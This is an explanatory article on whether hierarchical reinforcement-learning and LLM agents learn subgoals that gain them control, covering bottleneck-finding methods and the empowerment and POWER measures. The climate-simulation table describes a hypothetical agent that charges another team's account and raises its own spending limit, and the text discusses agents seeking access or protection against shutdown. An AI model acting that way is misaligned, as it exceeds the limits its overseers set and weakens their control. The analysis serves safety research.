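# Do hierarchical agents learn subgoals that gain them control?

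## What is a subgoal generator, and when does a subgoal count as gaining control?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It might steer a robot, play a game, book a flight or run an experiment on rented computers. Many agents break such a task into subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate condition that an agent aims for because it helps with a further goal. For example, a delivery robot may aim to reach the lift because it has to take a parcel to the fourth floor. The part of the agent that proposes subgoals is its subgoal generator. It can be a short program, a neural network or a large language model (LLM) that writes the subgoals in English.

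Some subgoals leave an agent able to do more than its task requires. For example, a robot that picks up a master key to open one office can then open all of them. If subgoal generators tend to propose such steps, agents will gather access, money, spare options or protection against shutdown while pursuing ordinary goals, and the people who oversee them need to know this. Whether generators have this tendency depends a good deal on what "control" means and where the subgoals come from.

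### Agents with two levels

Most of the exact work on subgoals comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, picks an action; the environment returns an observation; the agent updates its internal state and picks again. In the simplest case the agent observes the state of the environment in full, meaning everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. The standard model of that case is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's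 aim is a policy with the highest expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$.

That formula doesn't include subgoals, and in principle an agent can do without them. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that single actions are always enough to express the best policy. But that policy is hard to find when hundreds of steps separate the start from the reward, because an agent that decides one step at a time has many possible action sequences to search and little information about which steps mattered. Subgoals may reduce the same stretch to a handful of decisions. However, a poor set of subgoals slows learning, and discovering a good set can take more work than solving the task directly.

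In a two-level agent, the upper level picks a subgoal and the lower level carries it out, either because it was trained to reach such subgoals or because it is instructed to. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grasp. The algorithm picks grasping as a useful subgoal, sets up a separate reward for holding the object, and trains a lower-level policy on that reward. The upper level then learns when grasping helps with the task. Only the upper level's training depends on the task, so the lower level earns its reward for a successful grasp even when grasping doesn't help. The upper level can also spread its choice over several subgoals. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), it assigns each one a probability, and the agent's action probabilities are an average over the lower-level policies, weighted by those subgoal probabilities.

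The usual building block for the lower level is the option, a reusable behaviour that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three parts:

- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy $\pi$, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

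Their example is opening a door. The option may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. After each action, the option either stops, with the probability that $\beta$ gives for the new state, or continues with another action. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the upper level can choose either kind. An option does not need a subgoal (one that drives forward for ten seconds and stops has none), but much of the research concerns options meant to reach a particular condition.

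### Where subgoals come from

In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) define a subgoal generator as a function that takes the current state and returns a probability distribution over states to aim for. They trained theirs on worked solutions to Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), the Rubik's Cube and proofs of inequalities. Given a state from a solution, the network learned to predict the state a few steps later (four for the cube). When the system solves a new puzzle, the generator proposes a few candidate states and a low-level policy tries to reach each of them. The search drops the states the policy cannot reach and continues from whichever state seems closest to a solution. This training does not reward gaining control, but a generator that learns from examples will reproduce what they contain, so if the experts stop to fetch a key,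 it will propose fetching the key.

A subgoal generator does not have to be a neural network. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) presents a navigation system in which a readable program derives each new subgoal from laser-scan data and the final target. A second program compares the new subgoal with the old one and keeps the better one, and a local planner turns the chosen subgoal into movement.

When there are no worked solutions to copy, an algorithm can find subgoals by analyzing the environment. In a common method described by Klissarov and colleagues, the agent records which states lead to which in a single step. An algorithm treats this record as a graph and looks for bottleneck states, which most paths between two regions pass through. The standard example is a doorway, and another is a key that unlocks further levels of a game. The algorithm then creates an option for each bottleneck,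 with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. It can choose the bottlenecks without using the agent's final goal.

Subgoals can also come out of the task's own reward. In feudal reinforcement learning the upper level goes by the name of manager and the lower level by that of worker. In HIRO, a version that Klissarov and colleagues cover, the manager puts out a vector $g_t$ that stands for a desired change in the state $s_t$, and the worker's reward is

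$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2 ,$$

so that it rises as the new state $s_{t+1}$ gets closer to the one the manager specified. The manager itself learns from the reward for the task. No designer lists the good subgoals or says what makes one good; training strengthens whichever ones preceded a high reward.

An LLM generates subgoals as text. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) turn a user's instruction into a list of subgoals $[g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n]$ and then carry out each one through clicks and searches. The planner in *ALRM* (2026), a robot-arm system, instead creates subtasks as it goes, based on what the robot has just done. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes other variants, including systems that attach code to each subgoal to test whether the agent has achieved it, and systems that divide a task among specialist models. *Do LLM Agents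 Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls a plan hierarchical only if its subgoals break down into lower-level subtasks whose results feed back to the levels above, and classes a fixed list of steps separately.

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, to write down a subgoal before taking any action. The model then acts until it judges that it has met the subgoal. A short summary replaces the detailed record of its actions, and the model writes the next subgoal. It can retrieve the details if it needs them later. Across five tasks, which included stacking blocks, changing a tyre and playing text adventures, the average success rate rose from 21% to 42%. Success at the tyre task rose from 10% to 60%, but a task of moving objects between rooms stayed at 50%. When Hu and colleagues kept the subgoals on the tyre task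 but left the full record in place, success reached only 40%, so the remaining 20 points came from shortening the record.

These generators differ in what they can propose, which matters for questions about control. A method that searches a map can only select states on the map. A feudal manager can only propose changes in the quantities that describe the state. An LLM can propose anything it can put into words, so it can write "get the administrator's password" as easily as "open the spreadsheet". In HiAgent, the LLM that proposes subgoals also decides when it has met them, whereas the reinforcement-learning methods above use a formula.

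### When a subgoal gains control

A control-acquiring subgoal is one whose achievement increases what the agent can bring about afterwards. Sutton and colleagues mention a robot that docks with its battery charger. Docking qualifies because a charged robot can reach rooms that a nearly flat one cannot. Stacking a red block on a blue one usually does not qualify, and handing in finished work tends to narrow what an agent can still do. The definition depends on effects, so driving through a doorway to reach a parcel qualifies if it also gives the robot access to a new wing of the building, even if the robot's designers did not intend that. Measures of what an agent can bring about include empowerment and POWER. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choices can carry into its future states. POWER is the average optimal value obtainable from a state over a distribution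 of reward functions.

Gaining control can be entirely innocent, as in the charger example. Telling the innocent cases from the worrying ones requires two separate questions that people often confuse: whether the task needs the control, and whether the agent is allowed to have it. Control is necessary if the agent cannot do the task without it, and surplus if it goes beyond what the task needs. It is unauthorised if the agent takes it against limits set by the people responsible, whether or not the task needs it.

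Suppose a researcher asks an agent to run a climate simulation on rented machines. The machines cost $2 an hour, so the $200 budget buys 100 hours.

| | Permitted | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The simulation needs 80 hours. The agent rents 80. | The simulation turns out to need 130 hours. The agent rents 100 and charges the other 30 to another team's account. |
| Surplus | The simulation needs 80 hours. The agent rents all 100 and holds the spare machines idle. | The simulation needs 80 hours. The agent raises its own spending limit to $1,000 anyway. |

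The agent's need does not justify using the other team's account, and staying within budget does not explain the idle machines. The 130-hour simulation is especially important because the task and the limit conflict. The limit is useful only if the agent stops, reports the problem and leaves the job unfinished. An evaluation that counts only finished jobs would score the agent that took the money higher than one that stopped.

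Both questions are harder to answer outside a table. Control is necessary only if every possible way of doing the task requires it. If a coarser simulation would have satisfied the researcher and fitted into 100 hours, the agent did not need the extra 30. Surplus is also hard to judge, because nobody knows in advance exactly how long a simulation will run. Booking ten spare hours is a reasonable precaution against a likely overrun, even if they go unused, so it seems fairest to judge need by what the agent could have known when it booked.

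Permission depends on who has the authority to give it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a "chain of command" that settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Where the instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the world. Many real cases fall into these gaps. If nobody mentioned idle machines, holding them breaks no limit and is not unauthorised in the sense used here, even if the researcher is annoyed that it used up the budget.

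### Why an agent might pick up the key

Suppose an agent in a video game keeps picking up a key that gives it access to more of the game. There are three quite different explanations for this.

The environment may force an agent to gain control. If the exit is behind a locked door, every agent that gets out picks up the key, even if a programmer wrote its every move by hand. The level requires the key, so we learn very little about an agent by watching it pick the key up.

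An agent may also gain control because the designer's objective rewards it. Suppose the exit is in the open and the locked rooms contain nothing useful. The agent may still collect the key if its training included a bonus for empowerment, or simply for holding keys. It doesn't need this control to get out, but it is doing what its designer rewarded.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has learned to favour the key even though the exit is open and there is no bonus. Perhaps most of the training levels had a locked door in the way, and the habit carried over to a level where it serves no purpose. An LLM might pick up a similar habit from human writing, where people often arrange their access and funds before they start work. Such habits could be common if, as the thesis of instrumental convergence holds, some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals.

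To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter has to change the setup, not just watch the agent take the key. Two useful changes are moving the exit to the near side of the door, and removing the bonus and training the agent again. If the agent still takes the key after each change, learning is the more likely explanation. The experimenter also needs to check whether the agent picks up every object in reach, even pebbles, because that would show a habit of picking things up rather than of gaining control.

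Whether hierarchical agents learn subgoals that gain them control therefore depends on which of these explanations we mean. If locked doors stand between agents and their goals, the agents learn to gain control, with or without a hierarchy. If the objective rewards control, they learn to gain it by design, to the extent that training succeeds. It is much harder to tell whether learning favours control when neither the task nor the objective calls for it. That question matters most to somebody who gives an LLM agent a job it could finish with the access it already has.

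## Which subgoals do methods that map the environment choose?

Methods that map the environment choose subgoals by scoring states with a short formula, so they are the easiest to check for a tendency to gain control. They differ mainly in how they score the states.

### States that successful runs have in common

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, compared runs that reached the goal with runs that failed. Let $f_r(s)$ be the share of run $r$ that the agent spent in state $s$, which is the number of times $s$ appears in the run divided by the run's length. The diverse density of $s$ is the product of these shares over the successful runs, times $1 - f_r(s)$ for each failed run:

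$$\mathrm{DD}(s) = \prod_{r\ \text{successful}} f_r(s) \;\times \prod_{r\ \text{failed}} \bigl[1 - f_r(s)\bigr].$$

Every state that scores above a threshold becomes a subgoal.

Because the formula multiplies, a state that is missing from even one successful run scores zero. If the agent starts in the left room of a two-room maze and the goal is in the right room, every successful run goes through the doorway, but most squares in the middle of the left room are missing from at least one run. Failed runs lower the scores of the states where the agent spent its time. If it spent half of a failed run on one corner square, that square's score halves.

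McGovern and Barto used a maze of this kind. The agent began each episode somewhere in the left room, and 90% of the time it moved in the direction it chose. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002), which copied the setup, reports that diverse density brought a significant improvement within about 25 episodes. Some delay is unavoidable, since the agent has to reach the goal several times to produce enough successful runs to compare. The method also misses any doorway that isn't on the way to the current goal. Stolle and Precup later fixed this by pooling runs from many tasks with different goals, but their agent first had to learn to solve all those tasks.

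### The narrowest place between two states

Menache and colleagues wanted to find the doorway sooner. Their algorithm, Q-Cut, treats the map as a network of pipes and looks for the place where the least can flow through:

1. Turn each observed move from state $i$ to state $j$ into an arc. Its capacity is $n(i \to j)/n(i)$, the number of moves from $i$ to $j$ divided by the number of visits to $i$.
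2. Choose a source and a target. In the maze, the source was a random state in the left room and the target was the goal.
3. Find the minimum cut, which is the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from source to target. It splits the states into a source side $N_s$ and a target side $N_t$.
4. Keep the cut only if its quality is high enough.
5. Make a subgoal of the state at the far end of each arc in the cut. Train an option to reach it by replaying the recorded moves, with an artificial reward for arriving.

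The fourth step is the most revealing one for questions about control. The quality of a cut is

$$Q[N_s, N_t] = \frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s, N_t)},$$

where $|N_s|$ and $|N_t|$ are the numbers of states on the two sides and $A(N_s, N_t)$ is the number of arcs between them. Imagine a building with 200 states, in which one arc leads through each door. A door that divides the building in half scores $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. The door of a cupboard with five states inside scores $195 \times 5 = 975$. Menache and colleagues reason that easy access to a small area adds little to exploration. The cupboard gets its low score whether it contains a broom or the keys to the whole building, because the formula counts only the states that lie beyond the door.

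The experiment compared Q-Cut with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and has no subgoals. Q-Cut made a cut every 1,000 steps and identified the passage between the rooms. Averaged over 50 runs, its performance improved noticeably within two or three episodes and was close to optimal after 20 to 30. After 25 episodes, the Q-learning agent had spent most of its time in the left room, while the Q-Cut agent had visited the passage more than anywhere else.

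In larger mazes, one cut through the whole map may miss doors in side branches, so Menache and colleagues split the map at each bottleneck they found and made new cuts in the pieces. In a maze of six rooms, this version found its first doorway halfway through the first episode, on average, and its third doorway by the middle of the second episode. It could find doorways before the agent knew where the goal was.

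Q-Cut still needs a map of everywhere the agent has been. L-Cut, which Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto published in 2005, instead builds a small map from each episode and cuts that. A state becomes a subgoal if it appears on enough of these maps and is a boundary on a large enough share of those.

### States on many shortest paths

Some useful states don't separate anything. Suppose an open grid has one special action that jumps between two distant squares. No narrow passage divides the grid, so a cut finds nothing of interest, but the jump is part of many shortest routes. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that being on such routes is also what makes a doorway useful. They scored each state $v$ by

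$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from state $s$ to state $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $w_{st}$ is a weight for that pair of states. If every weight is 1, this is betweenness centrality, a standard measure from the study of networks. States that score higher than their immediate neighbours become subgoals.

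The formula gave sensible results in five small environments:

| Environment | Main subgoals |
|---|---|
| Two rooms | The squares on either side of the doorway |
| Grid with a shortcut | The two ends of the jump |
| Taxi on a 5 × 5 grid | Reaching the passenger, reaching the destination with the passenger on board, and narrow points on the grid |
| Playroom with switches and toys | States next to a change in the light, the music or a toy monkey's fright |
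| Tic-tac-toe | Positions where the next move can create a fork, which threatens to win in two ways at once |

In the first two environments and the playroom, Şimşek and Barto gave the agent 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. They compared an agent with single actions only, an agent that also had options for the high-betweenness states, and an agent with the same number of options for random states. The betweenness options saved many steps. Random options sometimes helped, but much less, so most of the gain came from the choice of states. The tic-tac-toe result is weaker evidence because Şimşek and Barto ran no comparison with random options and gave the fork-making option a high starting value so that the agent would try it often.

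The weights $w_{st}$ can make the score depend on reward. In tic-tac-toe, paths that ended in a win counted 1 and all others counted 0, so forks scored highest. In a separate test, the penalty for moving from a dark square was 100 times the penalty for moving from a light one. Gaps in the dark area then acted as doorways, which shows that penalties can create bottlenecks as walls do. A version of the betweenness method that worked from short stretches of a random walk found these gaps, but L-Cut found almost no subgoals.

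### Following an eigenvector to the far end

Spectral methods often choose entirely different subgoals. They describe the map with a matrix and use its eigenvectors, which capture how easily an agent wanders from one part of the map to another.

Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and a 0 for every other pair. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each state's number of neighbours. In its simplest form, the graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$. (Klissarov and colleagues use a rescaled form, $D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2}$, in their survey.) An eigenvector $e$ satisfies $Le = \lambda e$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, and assigns a value $e(s)$ to every state. On a connected map, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and its eigenvector has the same value everywhere. The second eigenvector, which has the next smallest eigenvalue, changes as gradually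 as possible across the map.

Machado and colleagues used these vectors in 2017 to build eigenoptions. In the simplest case, the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r(s, s') = e(s') - e(s),$$

so the option climbs towards higher values. It stops where no action has a positive value.

A corridor of five states shows how much this can differ from betweenness. The eigenvector values below are scaled for convenience, and betweenness counts each pair of states in both directions.

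| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Second eigenvector | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Third eigenvector, sign reversed | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Betweenness is highest in the middle of the corridor and has its lowest possible value at the ends. An option that climbs the second eigenvector passes through the middle and stops at state 5. Reversing the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, whose option stops at state 1. However, the third eigenvector can lead to the middle, so a full set of eigenoptions may have both central states and dead ends as subgoals.

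Much the same happens with two rooms. The second eigenvector changes fastest around the doorway, so researchers also use it to find bottlenecks. But its highest values are deep inside one of the rooms, often in a far corner, so the option takes the agent through the doorway and on to that area. The claim that subgoals are bottlenecks is therefore only partly true.

Far corners make sense as subgoals if the aim is to explore. An agent that moves to a random neighbouring state at each step takes 16 steps on average to cross the five-state corridor. With an eigenoption, the agent can cross it with a single decision. Klissarov and colleagues report that eigenoptions can greatly reduce the number of decisions an agent needs to get between two randomly chosen states. In their 2019 work on covering options, Jinnai and colleagues argued that one option based on the second eigenvector is enough, because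 it minimises the time a random high-level policy takes to visit every state.

### Which hierarchy works best for many tasks?

Each of these scores is based on a guess about what makes a good subgoal. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, instead asked which set of subgoals makes new tasks easiest to solve. Each task was to find the shortest path between two places on a map, and they included every pair of start and goal. They considered every way of dividing the map into regions, with an option for each way out of a region. The agent could reuse the options in every task but needed a separate top-level policy for each task.

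To score a hierarchy $H$, imagine filling in all of these policies at random. The score is the probability that they happen to produce the correct solution to every task:

$$P(\text{solutions} \mid H) = \prod_i \frac{1}{k_i}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the steps of all the solutions, and $k_i$ is the number of choices the agent has at step $i$. If the agent is choosing what an option does in a state, $k_i$ is the number of actions available there. If it is making a top-level choice, $k_i$ is the number of actions plus the number of available options. If it is doing both, $k_i$ is the product of the values from those two cases. If the choice was already made in an earlier task, $k_i$ is 1.

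An option shared by many solutions raises the score because the agent has to get it right only once, while a useless option lowers it by adding a wrong choice at the top level. On a grid with four rooms, the best hierarchy divides the map at the doorways. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, it divides the possible states into three regions, one for each position of the largest disc.

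Solway and colleagues proved that the hierarchy with the highest score also has the lowest geometric mean number of trial-and-error attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task or subtask. For four ways of dividing the rooms, this mean ranged from 685 to 65,947.

Solway and colleagues' result is better evidence about subgoals in general than the success of Q-Cut. Menache and colleagues wrote a preference for large areas into Q-Cut's formula, so its choice of doorways is unsurprising. Solway and colleagues' score rewards only finding solutions quickly, yet doorways still scored highest. But the result depends on the choice of tasks. If every task began and ended in the same room, no solution would cross a doorway, and an option for reaching one would be useless.

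In a simulation in the same paper, an agent with options for reaching doorways learned a route across the rooms much faster than an agent with no options. An agent with options for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either. This result seems to count against spectral methods, though Solway and colleagues did not test them. An eigenoption can carry an agent across several rooms, which helps when the agent does not know where the reward is, but it may be a poor building block for a shortest route.

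### People choose bottlenecks too

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find the same hierarchies. In the first of four experiments, 40 participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations, each with three neighbours. They saw which locations were next to each other but never saw a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop, which they could ride to from any location while making deliveries. After adjustment for chance, they chose one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others.

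The bus stop might have prompted people to look for a central place, so the other experiments left it out. Ten participants who had to name any one location on the shortest route between two others tended to name the bottleneck. In a third experiment, 21 participants judged whether a location was on the shortest route, and they were quicker to answer correctly when it was a bottleneck. The last experiment used a Tower of Hanoi problem with two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between regions. Of 35 participants, 17 usually chose the solution with fewer crossings and seven usually chose the other.

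These towns had such obvious bottlenecks that almost any theory would have predicted the results. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test with 806 participants and 30 randomly sampled maps. The participants made practice trips and then said which locations they would use as subgoals. Correa and colleagues added short trips to less-visited places so that people would not pick a location merely because they had been there most often. Betweenness matched the answers better than the alternatives, including Solway and colleagues' hierarchy. Correa and colleagues think people choose subgoals that make planning require less computation, and that betweenness approximates this well.

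In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov and colleagues (2020) found that the tasks and rewards people had encountered also influenced how they divided up an environment. This could help or hurt them on new tasks, depending on what those tasks were.

### Access first, reward second

Most of these methods choose subgoals based far more on where an agent can go than on the reward it will find there. Klissarov and colleagues call bottlenecks largely task-agnostic, because they depend on which moves are possible. If the goal moves to another corner of the second room, the doorway is still useful. Reward can also affect the choice. Diverse density requires data on which runs succeeded, Q-Cut may use the goal as its target, and betweenness can weight some paths more heavily. In 2025 Tse and colleagues built spectral options from a representation that includes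 reward, and these options explored differently around areas with negative reward.

An agent that uses one of these methods may therefore head for a doorway that its present task doesn't require. This behaviour is weak evidence about whether learning favours access, because the designer chose the score, and changing the score changes the subgoals, as in the corridor. Solway and colleagues' result seems more general, because the doorways there follow from having many different tasks to solve.

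Most of the evidence for cuts and betweenness comes from small worlds with separate, countable states. The algorithms need an explicit graph, which is hard to build when the states are camera images or joint angles. Randomness in the environment can also make the graph inaccurate. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) avoids the graph. Its agent learns about single squares and 3 × 3 blocks at the same time. Near a doorway, the squares in a block require different actions, so the agent switches to the single squares, and the algorithm counts these switches. It found the doorway by episode 40 and worked with up to 50% randomness, but the main tests were still on grids.

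Spectral methods can now use neural networks to estimate the eigenvectors from an agent's observations, without an explicit graph. Klissarov and colleagues list successes in continuous control, 3D navigation and Atari games, including some tasks in which both the goal and the layout changed. They also say that, with a few exceptions such as Solway and colleagues' work, it is not well understood how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent collect more reward.

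Even a well-placed subgoal can make a search harder. When Correa and colleagues put one halfway along a route across an open grid, it reduced the work for two systematic search algorithms but increased it for a random walk, which could often have reached the goal by chance without passing through the midpoint. Choosing subgoals too early can also cause problems. Many bottleneck methods analyse the map once and then fix their options, so if the agent later discovers a new area, it has no option for getting there.

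## Does reaching a bottleneck give an agent control?

Q-Cut and betweenness favour states that connect different parts of a map. The number of routes through a state doesn't measure how much an agent can do once it gets there. To compare the two, we need a measure of control.

### Two ways to measure control

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues think this is because we like to be prepared, and they present empowerment as a way to put a number on preparedness. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains, their version considers a fixed sequence of $n$ actions and what the agent observes at the end of it. If the agent can observe the whole state, its empowerment in state $s$ is

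$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \ldots, a_n)} I(A_1, \ldots, A_n ;\, S_n \mid s),$$

where $S_n$ is the state after $n$ steps and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions at random. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent could do from $s$, whatever it actually does.

In a deterministic world, this comes down to counting. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one end state, so the agent can choose its sequences in proportions that make every reachable end state equally likely. If there are $N_n(s)$ such states, then

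$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N_n(s).$$

Eight reachable end states give 3 bits of empowerment, and sixteen give 4. In a world with chance events, counting end states can overstate empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each one lights a red or a green lamp at random. The agent can end up with either colour, but its empowerment is zero because the choice of button makes no difference. Salge and colleagues add that the agent must be able to sense its influence, so a button that lights a lamp the agent can't see adds nothing to its empowerment.

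POWER measures how well an agent could do at many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent each goal by a reward function $R$, which gives every state a reward. They then average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

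Here $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into a weighted average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

For example, let the reward of each state be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward there. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can choose among $N$ states, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters, its POWER is close to $N/(N+1)$.

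Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment mainly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon $n$ and ignores the agent's discount factor. In one example, the empowerment of a state depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it does not converge as $n$ grows. In another, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, but only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a later reward independently. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might fix such cases.

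POWER has two problems of its own. First, it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket counts as having the power to win, since some choice of ticket does win. Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses only the policies the agent knows. Under this variant, a doorway gives little power to an agent that hasn't learned its way around the next room. Second, POWER depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all the reward on a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

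The choice between the two kinds of measure can matter. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compared a trajectory version of empowerment with a POWER-related measure based on how likely a person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they pursued it. In randomly generated one-step environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. A panel with 1,000 settings for the colour of the lights gives almost 10 bits of empowerment but doesn't help someone who wants to leave the room.

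### Two rooms and a doorway

In a simple example, an agent moves between two rooms, each a grid of 3 × 3 squares. A single doorway square connects the middle squares of their facing walls, making 19 states in total. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

The doorway is a bottleneck. The other 18 squares form 153 pairs, and in 81 of them the two squares are in different rooms, so every path between them goes through the doorway. Far fewer pairs require a path through the centre of a room, because an agent can usually walk around it. But the centre has four neighbours, while the doorway has two. The table shows how many squares the agent can reach from each, with the empowerment in bits.

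| Steps ahead | From the doorway | From the centre of a room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 squares (1.58 bits) | 5 squares (2.32 bits) |
| 2 | 9 squares (3.17 bits) | 10 squares (3.32 bits) |
| 3 | 15 squares (3.91 bits) | 11 squares (3.46 bits) |
| 4 | 19 squares (4.25 bits) | 14 squares (3.81 bits) |
| 6 | 19 squares (4.25 bits) | 19 squares (4.25 bits) |

The doorway gives more control than the centre only when the agent can take three to five steps. With one step, the doorway gives only as much control as a corner. With six, the agent can reach the whole building from either the doorway or the centre, so the doorway has no advantage.

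POWER follows a similar pattern. Again, let rewards be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so the doorway has a POWER of about 3/4 and the centre about 5/6. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, both are close to 19/20. The doorway's POWER is then very slightly higher, because the other squares are 2.7 steps away on average, compared with 3.1 from the centre, so the agent reaches the best square sooner on average.

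A result from Turner and colleagues limits that lead. If an agent can always move in either direction between two neighbouring states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of those states differs by at most $1 - \gamma$. The doorway is two steps from the centre, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ their POWER differs by at most 0.02, and a patient agent that can always walk back gains almost no POWER by standing in the doorway.

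Room size also matters. If the rooms are so large that the agent can't reach the side or far walls in $n$ steps, it can reach $2n^2 + 1$ squares from the doorway and $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ from a square in the open. At five steps, that is 51 squares compared with 61. The wall on either side of the doorway blocks some routes, and the doorway makes up for this only when $n$ is large enough that an agent starting in the open would run out of space in its own room.

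Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, mapped empowerment five steps ahead. It was highest in the centre of one large room and near the doors in an environment with two rooms. They computed these maps exactly and then showed that a neural network could estimate them well from images of the environment.

Another experiment used a room with a locked door and a key. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then the peak moved near the door. Similarly, empowerment was high beside a box that the agent could push and low beside one that it couldn't. A map that records only the agent's position would not show this difference, because the squares beside the two boxes look the same on it.

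### When the door closes behind the agent

Now suppose the agent can step from the doorway into the right room but can't step back. It must still take this step to get anything it wants in the right room, so entering the room is as necessary a subgoal as before. But from the doorway the agent could eventually reach all 19 squares, and once inside it can reach only nine. Its long-run empowerment falls from 4.25 bits to 3.17. For a very patient agent, POWER falls from about 0.95 to 0.90.

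An agent that looks only one step ahead would count the step from the doorway into the room as a gain of 0.42 bits, because it can reach three squares within one step of the doorway and four within one step of the square just inside the room. But the step permanently cuts the agent off from more than half the building. An algorithm that records only which squares are next to each other can't tell the two buildings apart, so it would recommend the same subgoals in both.

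Without a time limit, no step in a deterministic world can increase the number of states an agent can reach, because the agent could already reach any later state by taking that step first. Steps it can undo leave the number unchanged, and steps it can't undo may reduce it. For example, someone who can pick up a master key can already get into every office, and having the key in hand only makes getting in quicker. We therefore need a time limit or a discount factor to say that a subgoal gains an agent control. This is reasonable, since robots have batteries and projects have deadlines, but whether a subgoal counts as gaining control may depend on the limit.

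Turner and colleagues describe Q-Cut as navigating towards "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". The doorway fits this description quite well, because reaching it helps with many different goals. If the agent is in the left room, any of 18 other squares could be its goal, and it has to go to the doorway to reach ten of them (the nine in the right room and the doorway itself). Going to the doorway would be a detour on the way to the other eight. The description would fit less well if most goals were in the agent's own room.

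However, the step through the one-way door also helps with nine of those goals, and it reduces control by both measures over any long horizon. So a step can be useful for many goals and still leave the agent with less control. The loss doesn't matter to an agent whose goal is in the right room, because it had no use for the squares it gives up. Turner and colleagues do not claim that Menache and colleagues' bottlenecks have high POWER.

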